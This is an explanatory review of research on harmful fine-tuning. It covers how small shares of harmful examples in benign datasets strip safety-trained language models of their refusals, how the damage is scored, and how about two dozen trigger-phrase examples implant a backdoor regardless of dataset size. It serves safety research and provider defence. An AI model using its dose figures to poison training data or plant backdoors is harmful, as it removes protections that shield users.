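# Small shares of harmful examples in benign fine-tuning datasets

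## What is mixed, and how the damage is measured

Developers normally train a large language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working malware, before they release it. Many also let customers train the model further on their own data, so that it picks up a company's style or a specialised task. This further training, called fine-tuning, can undo the safety training. If the customer's data contains examples of compliant answers to harmful requests, the model may begin to comply with harmful requests in general, including ones that aren't in the data. The harmful examples can be a small part of an otherwise ordinary dataset. The smallest share that still does damage matters to any company that trains its models on other people's data.

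### From safety training to a hosted model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large collection of text. At that stage it will continue almost anything, harmful or not. Developers then use safety training to teach it habits such as refusing harmful requests. They give it examples of good answers to imitate, or they collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust it towards the kind people prefer.

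Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. Each training example pairs a request with a target answer, sometimes with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) in front. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the target answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as finding the change in weights Δθ that minimises

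Σᵢ −log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the original weights, sᵢ for the system prompt, uᵢ for the user's request and aᵢ for the target answer in example i. The formula contains no term for whether an answer is acceptable. A harmful target pulls on the weights in the same way as a harmless one.

Three kinds of pair come up in the research. Placeholders stand in for the harmful content here.

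| Kind of pair | Request | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign example | Give a synonym for "quick". | Fast. |
| Harmful example | [something the model should refuse] | [an answer that does what was asked] |
| Safety example | [something the model should refuse] | [a polite refusal] |

A harmful example and a safety example can contain identical requests and differ only in the answer, so training on harmful examples teaches the model the opposite of what it learned in safety training.

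In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the pairs, and the company trains the model and keeps the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the usual sequence. The customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, one per line, and starts a job by naming the base model, the file and the training method. Minutes or hours later, the customer receives an identifier for the finished model and can send it requests. Microsoft (2025) lists much the same steps for its Azure AI Foundry service, which runs extra checks on the training data and the finished model's outputs. OpenAI is phasing out its own service. It closed the service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. Active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers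 have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Providers do not usually repeat the safety training after a customer's fine-tuning job. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give two reasons: repeating it for every job takes too much computing, and it may weaken the customisation the customer paid for. Unless another check catches the problem, any change the customer's file made to the model's refusals remains in the product.

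### Two kinds of customer

Harmful examples can get into a fine-tuning file by accident. A company may collect its training data from old conversations or the web and be unable to filter it, or not think to. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) call this imperfect curation in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. In their example, a firm wants a politically balanced editor for news articles but unknowingly trains it on articles that lean one way. Such a firm may never find out that its model is damaged. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusts the original safety training and does not test whether fine-tuning has removed it.

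Other customers add harmful examples on purpose. They may want a model that answers everything or, as Huang and colleagues suggest, they may want harmful answers to come from the provider's own servers so that the provider is legally liable. Neither kind of customer controls the training algorithm, but the deliberate one decides how many harmful examples go in and what they look like. Huang and colleagues think accidents are more common but that deliberate misuse worries providers more.

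Whether harmful examples are included by accident or on purpose matters when judging a defence. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that holds part of the model fixed during fine-tuning. The method preserved most refusals when five of the 100 training examples were harmful, but very few when fifteen were. That may be enough for a customer whose data is a few percent harmful by accident, but it does little against one who can deliberately add ten more harmful examples.

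Most of the experiments draw harmful examples at random from a public collection and mix them into harmless text. This models an accident fairly well, though real accidents probably introduce milder material than a collection assembled for its harmfulness. For deliberate misuse, the results are closer to a lower bound on the damage, since someone who picks examples for their effect should do at least as much damage as random selection would, provided the file gets through screening.

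### Ten harmful examples on their own

The research on small shares grew out of experiments that used no benign data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five passes through the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. None of the test requests had appeared in training. The harmfulness rate below is the fraction of answers that received the worst grade.

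| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five weight updates for Llama-2. The original and fine-tuned models had the same system prompt during testing, so the prompt does not explain the jump.

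The same team suggested why so few examples could have such a large effect, when safety training had used thousands or millions, in Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). The fine-tuned models complied with kinds of request that the ten examples had not covered. The team took this as a sign that fine-tuning had removed a guardrail and exposed abilities the model already had, rather than taught it new ones.

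A provider can simply reject a file that contains only harmful examples. But real customers' files are mostly legitimate, and a provider that rejected every file with any harmful examples would lose business. This raises the question of whether ten or a hundred harmful examples still weaken a model's refusals when mixed with thousands of benign ones. Answering it requires a comparison run with no harmful examples, because Qi and colleagues also found that purely benign data can weaken refusals, though less than harmful data does.

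### Counting the harmful examples

Describing a mixture requires the size of the dataset as well as the percentage of harmful examples. Two percent is one harmful example in a file of 50, but 1,000 in a file of 50,000. For the largest harmful share they tested, Bowen and colleagues mixed 100 harmful pairs from a public safety dataset into benign examples made from book passages. They split each passage in two, using the opening as the request and the continuation as the answer.

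| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size, N | All examples in the file | 5,000 |
| Harmful share, p | Harmful examples divided by all examples | 2% |
| Harmful count, k = p × N | Distinct harmful examples | 100 |
| Epochs | Full passes through the dataset | 5 |
| Batch size | Examples behind each change to the weights | 4 |
| Steps | Changes to the weights: N × epochs ÷ batch size | 6,250 |
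| Presentations | Times the model sees a harmful example: k × epochs | 500 |

Papers also call p the poisoning rate, the poison ratio or the harmful ratio. Training for more epochs doesn't change p or k, but the model sees each example more times. Here the model sees 25,000 examples during training, counting repeats, and 500 of them are harmful, which is still 2%.

With random shuffling, the 100 harmful examples land in about 97 of the 1,250 batches in each epoch, each nearly always alongside three benign ones. About 92% of the steps contain no harmful examples. The ten-example run on Llama-2, which had a batch size of ten, involved only 50 harmful presentations, a tenth as many, but all five of its steps contained only harmful examples. If dilution protects a model, the protection has to come from the thousands of harmless steps or from the benign examples that share a batch with harmful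 ones.

Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset size (N) at 5,000 examples and set the harmful share (p) at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2%, so the number of harmful examples (k) was 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Because the share and the count rise together, the results cannot show which of them is responsible for any damage.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers measure the damage by sending the fine-tuned model a set of harmful requests and scoring its responses, but they do not agree on what to score.

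The refusal rate is the fraction of harmful requests that the model declines. Researchers often compute it by searching answers for refusal phrases. Lee and colleagues look for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" in the first 400 characters of an answer, and also test whether the text is coherent. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it does not show what is in the answers that lack such phrases.

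The attack success rate comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it as the fraction of requests for which at least one of up to K answers counts as a success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. The rate over repeated attempts is the relevant one for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a customer damaged a model by accident, the single-attempt rate is probably closer to what ordinary users will experience.

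Classifier-based harmfulness scores come from a second model that evaluates the answers. Huang and colleagues use a moderation model that labels each answer harmful or not. Lee and colleagues use Llama-Guard, a safety classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe. Qi and colleagues have GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5 against the written usage policy. Papers call several of these measures a "harmfulness score" or "harmful score", so a 4 in one paper and a 40% in another may describe similar models.

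StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, measures how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2.

A refusal scores 0, as does a rambling answer with nothing usable in it. An answer with a 3 for specificity and a 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Bowen and colleagues report how much the average score over 50 requests changed after fine-tuning. The average doesn't show how many requests the model answered, because 0.5 could mean full answers to half of them or half-useful answers to all of them.

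These measures often give conflicting results for the same text. Lee and colleagues classified 91,090 answers to harmful requests using both refusal phrases and Llama-Guard, and the two conflicted on 9,653 (about 11%). In 8,917 of those cases, the answer matched no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Some of these answers restate the request and then say it is illegal or unethical, which gives the user no help. In the other 736, the answer matched a refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it unsafe. The choice of measure can also change whether a defence appears to work. With 100 harmful examples, holding part of the model fixed left refusals close to zero by phrase matching, but reduced the number of answers Llama-Guard rated unsafe on all six models tested.

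Qi and colleagues used several tools to score the answers of their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models. Each figure is the percentage of answers that a given tool flagged as harmful.

| Scorer | Before | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (toxicity classifier) | 0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Refusal keywords absent | 4.6 | 77.0 | 90.9 |
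| GPT-4 judge, worst grade | 1.8 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

The two moderation tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language and miss most malware and fraud, which can be politely worded. Keyword matching misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. It missed instructions for a cyberattack because they ended with a note that such attacks are illegal. It flagged an article on vaccines and autism that the model had written when asked for disinformation, although the article concluded that there was no link.

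Keyword matching tends to exaggerate the harm from jailbreak prompts, because those prompts often produce answers that are neither refusals nor useful. Souly and colleagues compared automatic scorers with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching scored 0.48 too high and StrongREJECT 0.01 too high. Nguyen and colleagues found a wider gap for jailbreaks that translate the request into a less common language. These succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% of the time according to a judge model following the StrongREJECT criteria. On one of the three models they tested, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

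The results of the next experiments are shown as dose curves, which plot measured harm against the share or number of harmful examples. The choice of scorer can affect the curve's slope as well as its height. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from ten to 100, their keyword measure rose by 14 percentage points, while the GPT-4 judge's scores for the same answers changed by three.

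## Experiments that vary the harmful share in a dataset of fixed size

Most experiments on mixtures fix the size of the dataset, usually at 1,000 examples, and vary the proportions of harmful and benign examples. Researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each version and plot the harmfulness score against the harmful share. The dataset size, number of epochs and batch size are the same for every copy, so each goes through the same number of weight updates, and longer training can't explain why one copy ends up more harmful than another.

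In these experiments, more harmful examples generally did more damage, but the amount varied widely. With 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000, one fine-tuned model scored 16% for harmfulness and another scored 95%. The experiments used different models, harmful data, learning rates and scoring methods, so the harmful share alone is a poor predictor of the damage.

### The first sweeps

The earliest sweeps date from 2024. They tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but later papers have copied much of their design.

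Huang and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training and safety-trained it on 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with answers labelled safe or harmful. They then mixed harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails into SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label positive or negative. Each mixture had 1,000 examples, and they trained the model on it for 20 passes. For comparison, they did the same with a copy that had no safety training.

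Both copies became more harmful as the share rose. The safety-trained copy held up slightly better, but it too became harmful once the share was high enough. The team also measured the loss on the safety-training examples, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the refusals it was trained on, and embedding drift, which is how far fine-tuning had moved the model's internal representations of those examples. Both measures grew with the share in the safety-trained copy. In the other copy the loss started high and stayed there, presumably because that copy had never been trained to refuse. The safety-trained copy seems to have forgotten its refusals gradually, rather than keeping them up to some threshold and then losing them abruptly.

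The curve depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Huang and colleagues chose a rate of 0.00001, partly because fine-tuning at that rate did not raise the harmfulness score much. They argue that a commercial provider would prefer this rate too, since the model still learns its task. That is plausible, but it means their curve applies to providers that choose the learning rate carefully.

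Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used datasets of 3,000 examples and took the benign examples from BeaverTails as well. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, for four epochs at five harmful shares between 10% and 30%. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 300 to 900 raised the fraction of answers that a moderation classifier flagged as harmful only from 35.2% to 40.9%. For Vicuna-7B, another open model, the fraction rose from 40.5% at a share of 10% to 43.8% at 25%.

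A control run casts doubt on the impression from these figures that the first 300 harmful examples did nearly all the damage. The team took the dataset with the 30% share, removed every example labelled harmful and trained Llama-2 on the rest. The classifier still flagged 32.0% of the answers, so the 900 harmful examples account for roughly nine of the 40.9 points. The remainder could come from benign fine-tuning, from harmful pairs that the labels missed, or from a classifier that flags too readily.

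### Undefended baselines from 2026

Most tests of newer models come from papers that propose defences. To show that a defence works, researchers also run ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixtures, and those baseline scores show how the effect changes with the harmful share. Four papers from 2026 report baseline scores at several harmful shares.

The baseline in *Surgery* (2026) is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned for five epochs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) also used GSM8K, but with the older Llama-2-7B, after giving it their own safety training. *GradShield* (2026) includes an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which the benign task is summarising dialogues. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned the much newer Qwen-3.5-4B on SST-2, GSM8K and AG News, in which the model sorts news items into four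 topics.

The table lists these sweeps alongside the earlier ones. "Flagged" means the percentage of answers to held-out harmful requests that the BeaverTails moderation classifier marked as harmful.

| Source | Model | Benign data | N | Epochs; learning rate | Measure | Score at each harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2024, history) | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 1,000 | 20; 0.00001 | Flagged | Rises with share (plotted only) |
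| Choi and colleagues (2024, history) | Llama-2-7b-chat | BeaverTails | 3,000 | 4; 0.00002 | Flagged | 10%: 35.2; 15%: 37.3; 20%: 39.4; 25%: 39.9; 30%: 40.9 |
| Bowen and colleagues (2024, history) | 24 open models | Book passages | 5,000 | 5; 0.00005 | Change in StrongREJECT score | 0 to 2%: generally rises with share (plotted only) |
| *Surgery* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 1,000 | 5; 0.000005 | Flagged | 0%: 15.1; 5%: 21.0; 10%: 27.6; 15%: 25.8; 20%: 28.0 |
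| Nguyen, Le and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 1,000 | 20; 0.00001 | Flagged | 0%: 2.1; 5%: 10.7; 10%: 15.6; 15%: 19.1; 20%: 23.9; 25%: 27.9 |
| *GradShield* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dialogue summaries | 1,000 | 3; 0.0001 | Attack success rate, % | 10%: 95; 30%: 98; 50%: 98; 70%: 99; 90%: 97 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | SST-2 | 1,000 | 20; 0.00001 | Flagged | 5%: 42.5; 10%: 43.7; 25%: 51.6; 50%: 54.6 |
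| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | AG News | 1,000 | 20; 0.00001 | Flagged | 5%: 43.4; 10%: 44.5; 25%: 51.7; 50%: 54.5 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | GSM8K | 1,000 | 20; 0.00001 | Flagged | 5%: 47.0; 10%: 51.0; 25%: 60.5; 50%: 63.7 |

The *Surgery* baseline updated all of the model's weights. The other experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, so their learning rates are not directly comparable with that of *Surgery*.

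Baselines from defence papers are slanted, because a defence only looks useful if the undefended model fails, which gives researchers a reason to pick settings in which it does. Entesari and Fazlyab, for instance, say that they trained for 20 epochs so that the defences would face sustained exposure to harmful data. The *Antibody* and *Beyond Average Safety* baselines also both use the settings that Huang and colleagues used in 2024 (1,000 examples, 20 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001), so the similarity of their results, in which harm rises gradually, is partly due to the shared set-up.

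None of the four papers tests a share between zero and 5%. If a company's data contains harmful examples by accident, their share is probably in that range.

### Gradual, levelling and saturated curves

The *Antibody* baseline comes closest to a steady rise. Between 5% and 25%, its harm scores lie within 0.7 points of a straight line that rises about 0.86 points for each extra percentage point of harmful data. Extended back to a share of zero, that line gives a score of 6.4%, but the model fine-tuned on clean data scored 2.1%, so the curve must be steeper at the start. The first 50 harmful examples added 8.6 points, and each further 50 added half as much on average. The slope changes somewhere between zero and 5%, where the experiment has no measurements.

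In the *Surgery* baseline, the first 100 harmful examples added 12.5 points to the score and the next 100 added only 0.4. The score dips at a share of 15%, which suggests that differences of a couple of points are noise. The model still had safety left to lose when the curve levelled off, since the classifier did not flag about 72% of the answers at the highest share. The choice of test questions doesn't explain the plateau either, because at a share of 10%, requests from two other collections of harmful prompts gave scores of 28.8% and 30.9%, close to the original 27.6%. The low learning rate may have kept the model from changing further, or the classifier may miss many compliant answers.

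In the *GradShield* baseline, the attack success rate rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 95% at the lowest share tested, leaving almost no room for a further rise at higher shares. A GPT judge's grade rose from 1.16 to 4.97 and then also stayed about the same. The sweep shows that nearly all the damage happens below 10%, but it gives no other information about how the damage grows with the share.

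Using 100 harmful examples in 1,000 had a much larger effect in *GradShield* than in the other experiments, probably in part because the model's learning rate was ten times that of the other two LoRA baselines. Repetition doesn't explain the difference. The *GradShield* model had the highest score, although over three epochs it was trained on harmful examples only 300 times, compared with 500 in *Surgery* and 2,000 in both *Antibody* and *Beyond Average Safety*.

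The attack success rate also depends heavily on which harmful examples are used. *GradShield* includes a test that added 100 harmful examples to 1,000 dialogue summaries and changed only the source of the harmful examples, keeping the harmful share at 9% and the training settings the same. The attack success rate reached 98% with direct questions and explicitly harmful answers, but 16% with Anthropic's red-teaming data, which is milder as training material. This gap is far larger than any difference between neighbouring shares in the table. A limit on the harmful share that is safe for one kind of harmful example may therefore be much too high for another.

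The scores for Qwen-3.5-4B need careful interpretation because the classifier flagged 35.0% of the model's answers even before the model was trained on any harmful examples. Entesari and Fazlyab had already given it extra safety training on 5,000 safe question-and-answer pairs, which lowered the share from 43.0% to 35.0%. The same training raised the share for two other models, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 55.3% to 78.6%. Models that start with such high shares of flagged answers are not good stand-ins for a commercial product that has had careful safety training.

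The cut-off is part of the difficulty. The classifier gives each answer a probability for every category of harm, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if its highest probability exceeded 0.4. The median of these highest probabilities was 0.30 for the safety-trained model, close enough to the cut-off that a small shift could push many answers over it. After fine-tuning on SST-2 with a 50% harmful share, the median was 0.45. The upper quartile also rose, from 0.50 to 0.71, so the change was not confined to borderline answers.

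Qwen's results are also hard to interpret at low harmful shares. On SST-2, raising the share from 5% to 10% added 1.2 points, but repeated runs at either share varied by about four points. Raising it from 5% to 50% produced a clear increase of 11 to 17 points across the three tasks, but required ten times as many harmful examples.

*Beyond Average Safety* and *GradShield* do not include a run on purely benign data in their sweeps, so some of Qwen's increase from 35.0% to 42.5% at a 5% harmful share may come from the benign film reviews. Compared with the purely benign runs in the other two papers, a 20% harmful share raised the score by 12.9 points in *Surgery* and 21.9 points in *Antibody*.

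The benign task also affects how harmful the model becomes, but the direction of the effect varies between models. Llama-3-8B in *Surgery* and Llama-2-7B in *Antibody* both ended up more harmful when the benign data was film reviews than when it was maths. At a harmful share of 20%, for example, the *Antibody* scores were 36.3% with film reviews (SST-2) and 23.9% with maths (GSM8K). Qwen-3.5-4B ended up more harmful with maths at every share.

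The choice of model also has no consistent effect. In *Surgery*, three models from different developers, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 27.3% and 27.6% at a harmful share of 10%. In *Antibody*, at a share of 20%, Qwen-2-7B scored 14.5% and Gemma-2-9B scored 32.1%.

### Shares of 2% and below

Only one sweep in the table, by Bowen and colleagues, covers the harmful shares that an ordinary company is likely to have by accident. They tested five shares, from zero to 2%, on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Higher shares generally led to more harmful behaviour. They published the curves only as plots, averaged over the models in each series, so readers have to estimate the size of the rise at each share from a graph. The work dates from 2024, so the models are from that year or earlier.

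They also fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's own service. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 picked up a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. GPT-4o has no score, but OpenAI's automated check of finished models gives a rough indication. It passed the version trained only on book passages and blocked every version trained with harmful examples, including the one with the fewest, 25 in 5,000. The check is imprecise, however, since it also blocked a version of GPT-4o mini trained without harmful examples.

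The main question of the study was whether larger models are easier to damage. To answer it, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

learned harm = a(series) + b(share) + β × log(number of parameters).

Learned harm is the rise in a model's average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. The regression includes a separate baseline for each of the eight series, a(series), and for each harmful share, b(share). These baselines keep other differences, such as one developer's safety training being better than another's, from being mistaken for effects of size. β therefore measures the difference in learned harm between larger and smaller models of the same series at the same share.

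For harmful questions after five epochs, β was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more harm on average, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. If the base is ten, it learned about 0.06 more. With either base, chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large.

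The true uncertainty is probably greater than the standard error implies. Models in one series share much of their training, so 24 models from eight series provide less information than 24 unrelated ones. The standard errors are grouped by model according to the paper's text, but by series according to its table caption. Grouping by series is more cautious, but eight groups are too few for the method to work well.

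The size effect appeared early, with a coefficient of 0.037 after one epoch and 0.062 after two, and changed little after that. Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, whatever it contains, so they may pick up the harmful behaviour faster. Alternatively, safety training may be easier to remove from a large model. One way to tell would be to compare how quickly large and small models learn a harmless behaviour from the same number of examples. If size helps just as much there, the effect is not specific to safety.

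In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger models learned less harm than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this and singled the series out only after seeing the results. The most extreme of eight estimates is likely to be extreme partly by luck, so they corrected for this in two ways. The first correction pulled each series' slope towards the average of all eight and still gave Gemma-2 a slope of −0.063 after five epochs, with a 96% probability that the true value is negative. The second gave −0.122, with a 95% range from −0.207 to −0.035.

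So the reversal is probably real, but its meaning is less clear. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the trend may reflect one unusually fragile small model rather than unusually robust large ones. Another possible cause is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Providers can't reliably judge vulnerability by size within a given family, because the average trend across eight series may not hold in another.

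Bowen and colleagues also tested whether the effect of model size fades as the harmful share gets smaller. If it did, large models would be no worse off than small ones at the low shares that accidents produce. They added a term to the regression that lets the effect of size vary with the share. A positive value means that size matters less at lower shares. After one epoch the value was 0.074, with a standard error of 0.021, which suggests fading. After five epochs it was 0.003, with the same standard error, which no longer suggests fading.

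The team calls this analysis exploratory and warns against reading too much into it, since the lowest share was 0.5%. They also predict that future models will be vulnerable to shares well below that. This prediction extends the trend in model size to models and shares they did not test, so it is not evidence about shares such as five harmful examples in 5,000. A later sweep of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B included shares as low as 0.2%, or 10 harmful examples in 5,000. Harm rose with the share, the learning rate and the number of epochs.

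### Why task accuracy barely moves

In these experiments, harmful examples hardly ever made a model much worse at its intended task, so a customer would rarely notice the damage from task performance. When the harmful share in the *Antibody* baseline rose from zero to 25%, the harmfulness score rose thirteenfold, while accuracy on maths problems fell only from 12.2% to 10.5%. In *Surgery*, accuracy fell from 67.2% with clean data to 65.1% at a harmful share of 20%. Qwen-3.5-4B labelled 98.5% of film reviews correctly at a share of 5% and 97.3% at 50%. Choi and colleagues measured how closely answers to harmless questions matched the reference answers, and found almost the same score at a share of 30% (0.504) as with purely benign data (0.511).

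One reason is that the task needs far fewer examples than the dataset contains. The *GradShield* sweep shows this most clearly. The model's score for summaries was 0.34 before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.52 with 900 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples in the data, and to 0.51 with 100 summaries and 900 harmful examples, so the 800 summaries that were replaced had contributed almost nothing. Maths is harder to learn than summarising, but Qwen-3.5-4B's score still fell only from 66.5% to 63.3% when the number of maths problems fell from 950 to 500.

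Training for many epochs helps as well. Huang and colleagues chose 20 epochs because the loss on the fine-tuning data was then close to zero, meaning the model had fitted nearly all the examples, harmful and benign. It can fit both because the two kinds of request look so different. What it learns from harmful questions therefore has little effect on how it handles film reviews, and the accuracy test contains only film reviews.

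Some of the accuracy tests are also too easy to reveal much, since a model that labels 98% of reviews correctly could lose a fair amount of ability before its score fell. The steady decline in *Antibody* is the most likely to reflect a real loss, but the harmful examples may not have caused it by interfering with learning. At a share of 25%, the model had 750 maths problems to learn from instead of 1,000, and that alone might explain a drop of 1.7 points.

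Choi and colleagues conclude that a developer who looks mainly at task performance can miss the damage. A firm that tests its new review classifier on more reviews will see a good result at any of these shares.

### What a fixed dataset size cannot separate

In all of these sweeps, as in Bowen and colleagues' datasets, the number of harmful examples rises with their share. Plotting each curve against the number instead of the percentage would not change its shape.

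In a dataset of fixed size, each added harmful example replaces a benign one, so the number of benign examples falls as the harmful share rises. This hardly matters at low shares. Bowen and colleagues' datasets, for example, ranged from 5,000 benign examples to 4,900. But a dataset of 1,000 with a 50% harmful share has only 500 benign examples. If benign examples help preserve refusals, having fewer of them causes part of the rise in harmfulness at high shares. If they weaken refusals, the harmful examples had a larger effect than the measured rise.

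Comparing results across papers doesn't show whether the number or the share of harmful examples matters. Bowen and colleagues' highest share, 2%, contains 100 harmful examples, as many as a 10% share in the 2026 baselines. If the number matters, those two conditions should do similar damage, but their scores are on different scales. Lee and colleagues' mixture of five harmful examples in 100 cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to 10% or less. The mildest mixture in *Antibody* has the same 5% share, but Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers only 10.7% of the time after training on it. These two experiments differ in model, task, training and scoring, so the contrast can't be attributed to the number of examples.

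A company that screens files of different sizes needs to know whether damage depends on the share of harmful examples or their number. Suppose it learns that a 10% share in a dataset of 1,000 examples does unacceptable damage, and a customer then uploads 50,000 examples. If damage depends on the share, the file would need 5,000 harmful examples to do the same harm. If it depends on the number, 100 would be enough, which is 0.2% of the file.

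## Experiments that separate the number of harmful examples from their share

To find out whether damage depends on the number of harmful examples or on their share, researchers have to vary the size of the dataset too. Two teams have done so. One found that the number of harmful examples decided the outcome and that a hundredfold increase in benign data hardly mattered, while the other found that the share explained nearly everything. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams trained for different lengths of time and measured different things.

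### The same harmful examples in a larger dataset

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples to study backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that a model is trained to show only when the prompt contains a trigger, here a fixed phrase. The backdoored model would refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the phrase followed the request.

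Each dataset combined harmful examples containing the trigger, an equal number of safety examples (refused harmful requests) without the trigger, and ordinary instructions and answers. A dataset of 1,000 with 20 harmful examples therefore also had 20 refusals and 960 benign examples. The team trained the model for one pass through the data, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 0.00005, and ran each combination five times. They tested it on harmful requests that the original model refused, and GPT-4o judged whether the fine-tuned model complied.

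The number of harmful examples largely determined how often the trigger worked. The team published the results as plots, but they also fitted an equation to them:

success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^k),

where N is the dataset size and k is the number of harmful examples. The term 0.86^k shrinks quickly as k grows, so N soon has almost no effect. The table gives success rates calculated from this equation.

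| Harmful examples | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

According to the equation, 23 or 24 harmful examples in 100,000 have the same effect as 20 in 1,000. If the share determined the effect, it would take 2,000. Dilution does matter when there are very few harmful examples. With ten, the success rate falls by about two-thirds from the smallest dataset to the largest.

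These rates are smoothed estimates, and the team warns that other equations could fit the same points. The equation used here cannot give a rate above 86%, although one model trained on 100 harmful examples in 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. It followed the same pattern but needed more harmful examples. The team could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a harmless backdoor that made it switch to German after the trigger. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 triggered examples. The equation they fitted to those runs gives 32 to 37 examples instead, so the equations are more reliable for showing that dataset size has a weak effect than for estimating exact counts.

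The learning rate had a much larger effect than the dataset size. In the German-switching runs with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of triggered examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more harmful examples at lower learning rates. A number of harmful examples that a provider finds tolerable at one learning rate may not be tolerable at a higher one.

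The order of the data also mattered. The backdoor formed most reliably when the harmful examples were spread evenly through the run, as they are with ordinary shuffling. When they all came first, later benign training weakened the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after about 100,000 benign examples. When they all came last, 100 were enough to form the backdoor but 20 were not, and more benign training beforehand raised the number required. The team has no good explanation for this increase.

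Examples that directly contradicted a backdoor removed it with far less data. The team took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German after the trigger and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

### What a backdoor with matched refusals leaves open

The fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The experiment therefore measured how a model learns a hidden exception to its refusals, whereas a customer's accidental harmful examples would have no trigger. This difference could affect how well benign data dilutes the harmful examples. None of the benign examples contained the trigger, so training on them was unlikely to change how the model responded to it. General refusals are more vulnerable to benign training, since Qi and colleagues found that benign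 data alone can weaken them.

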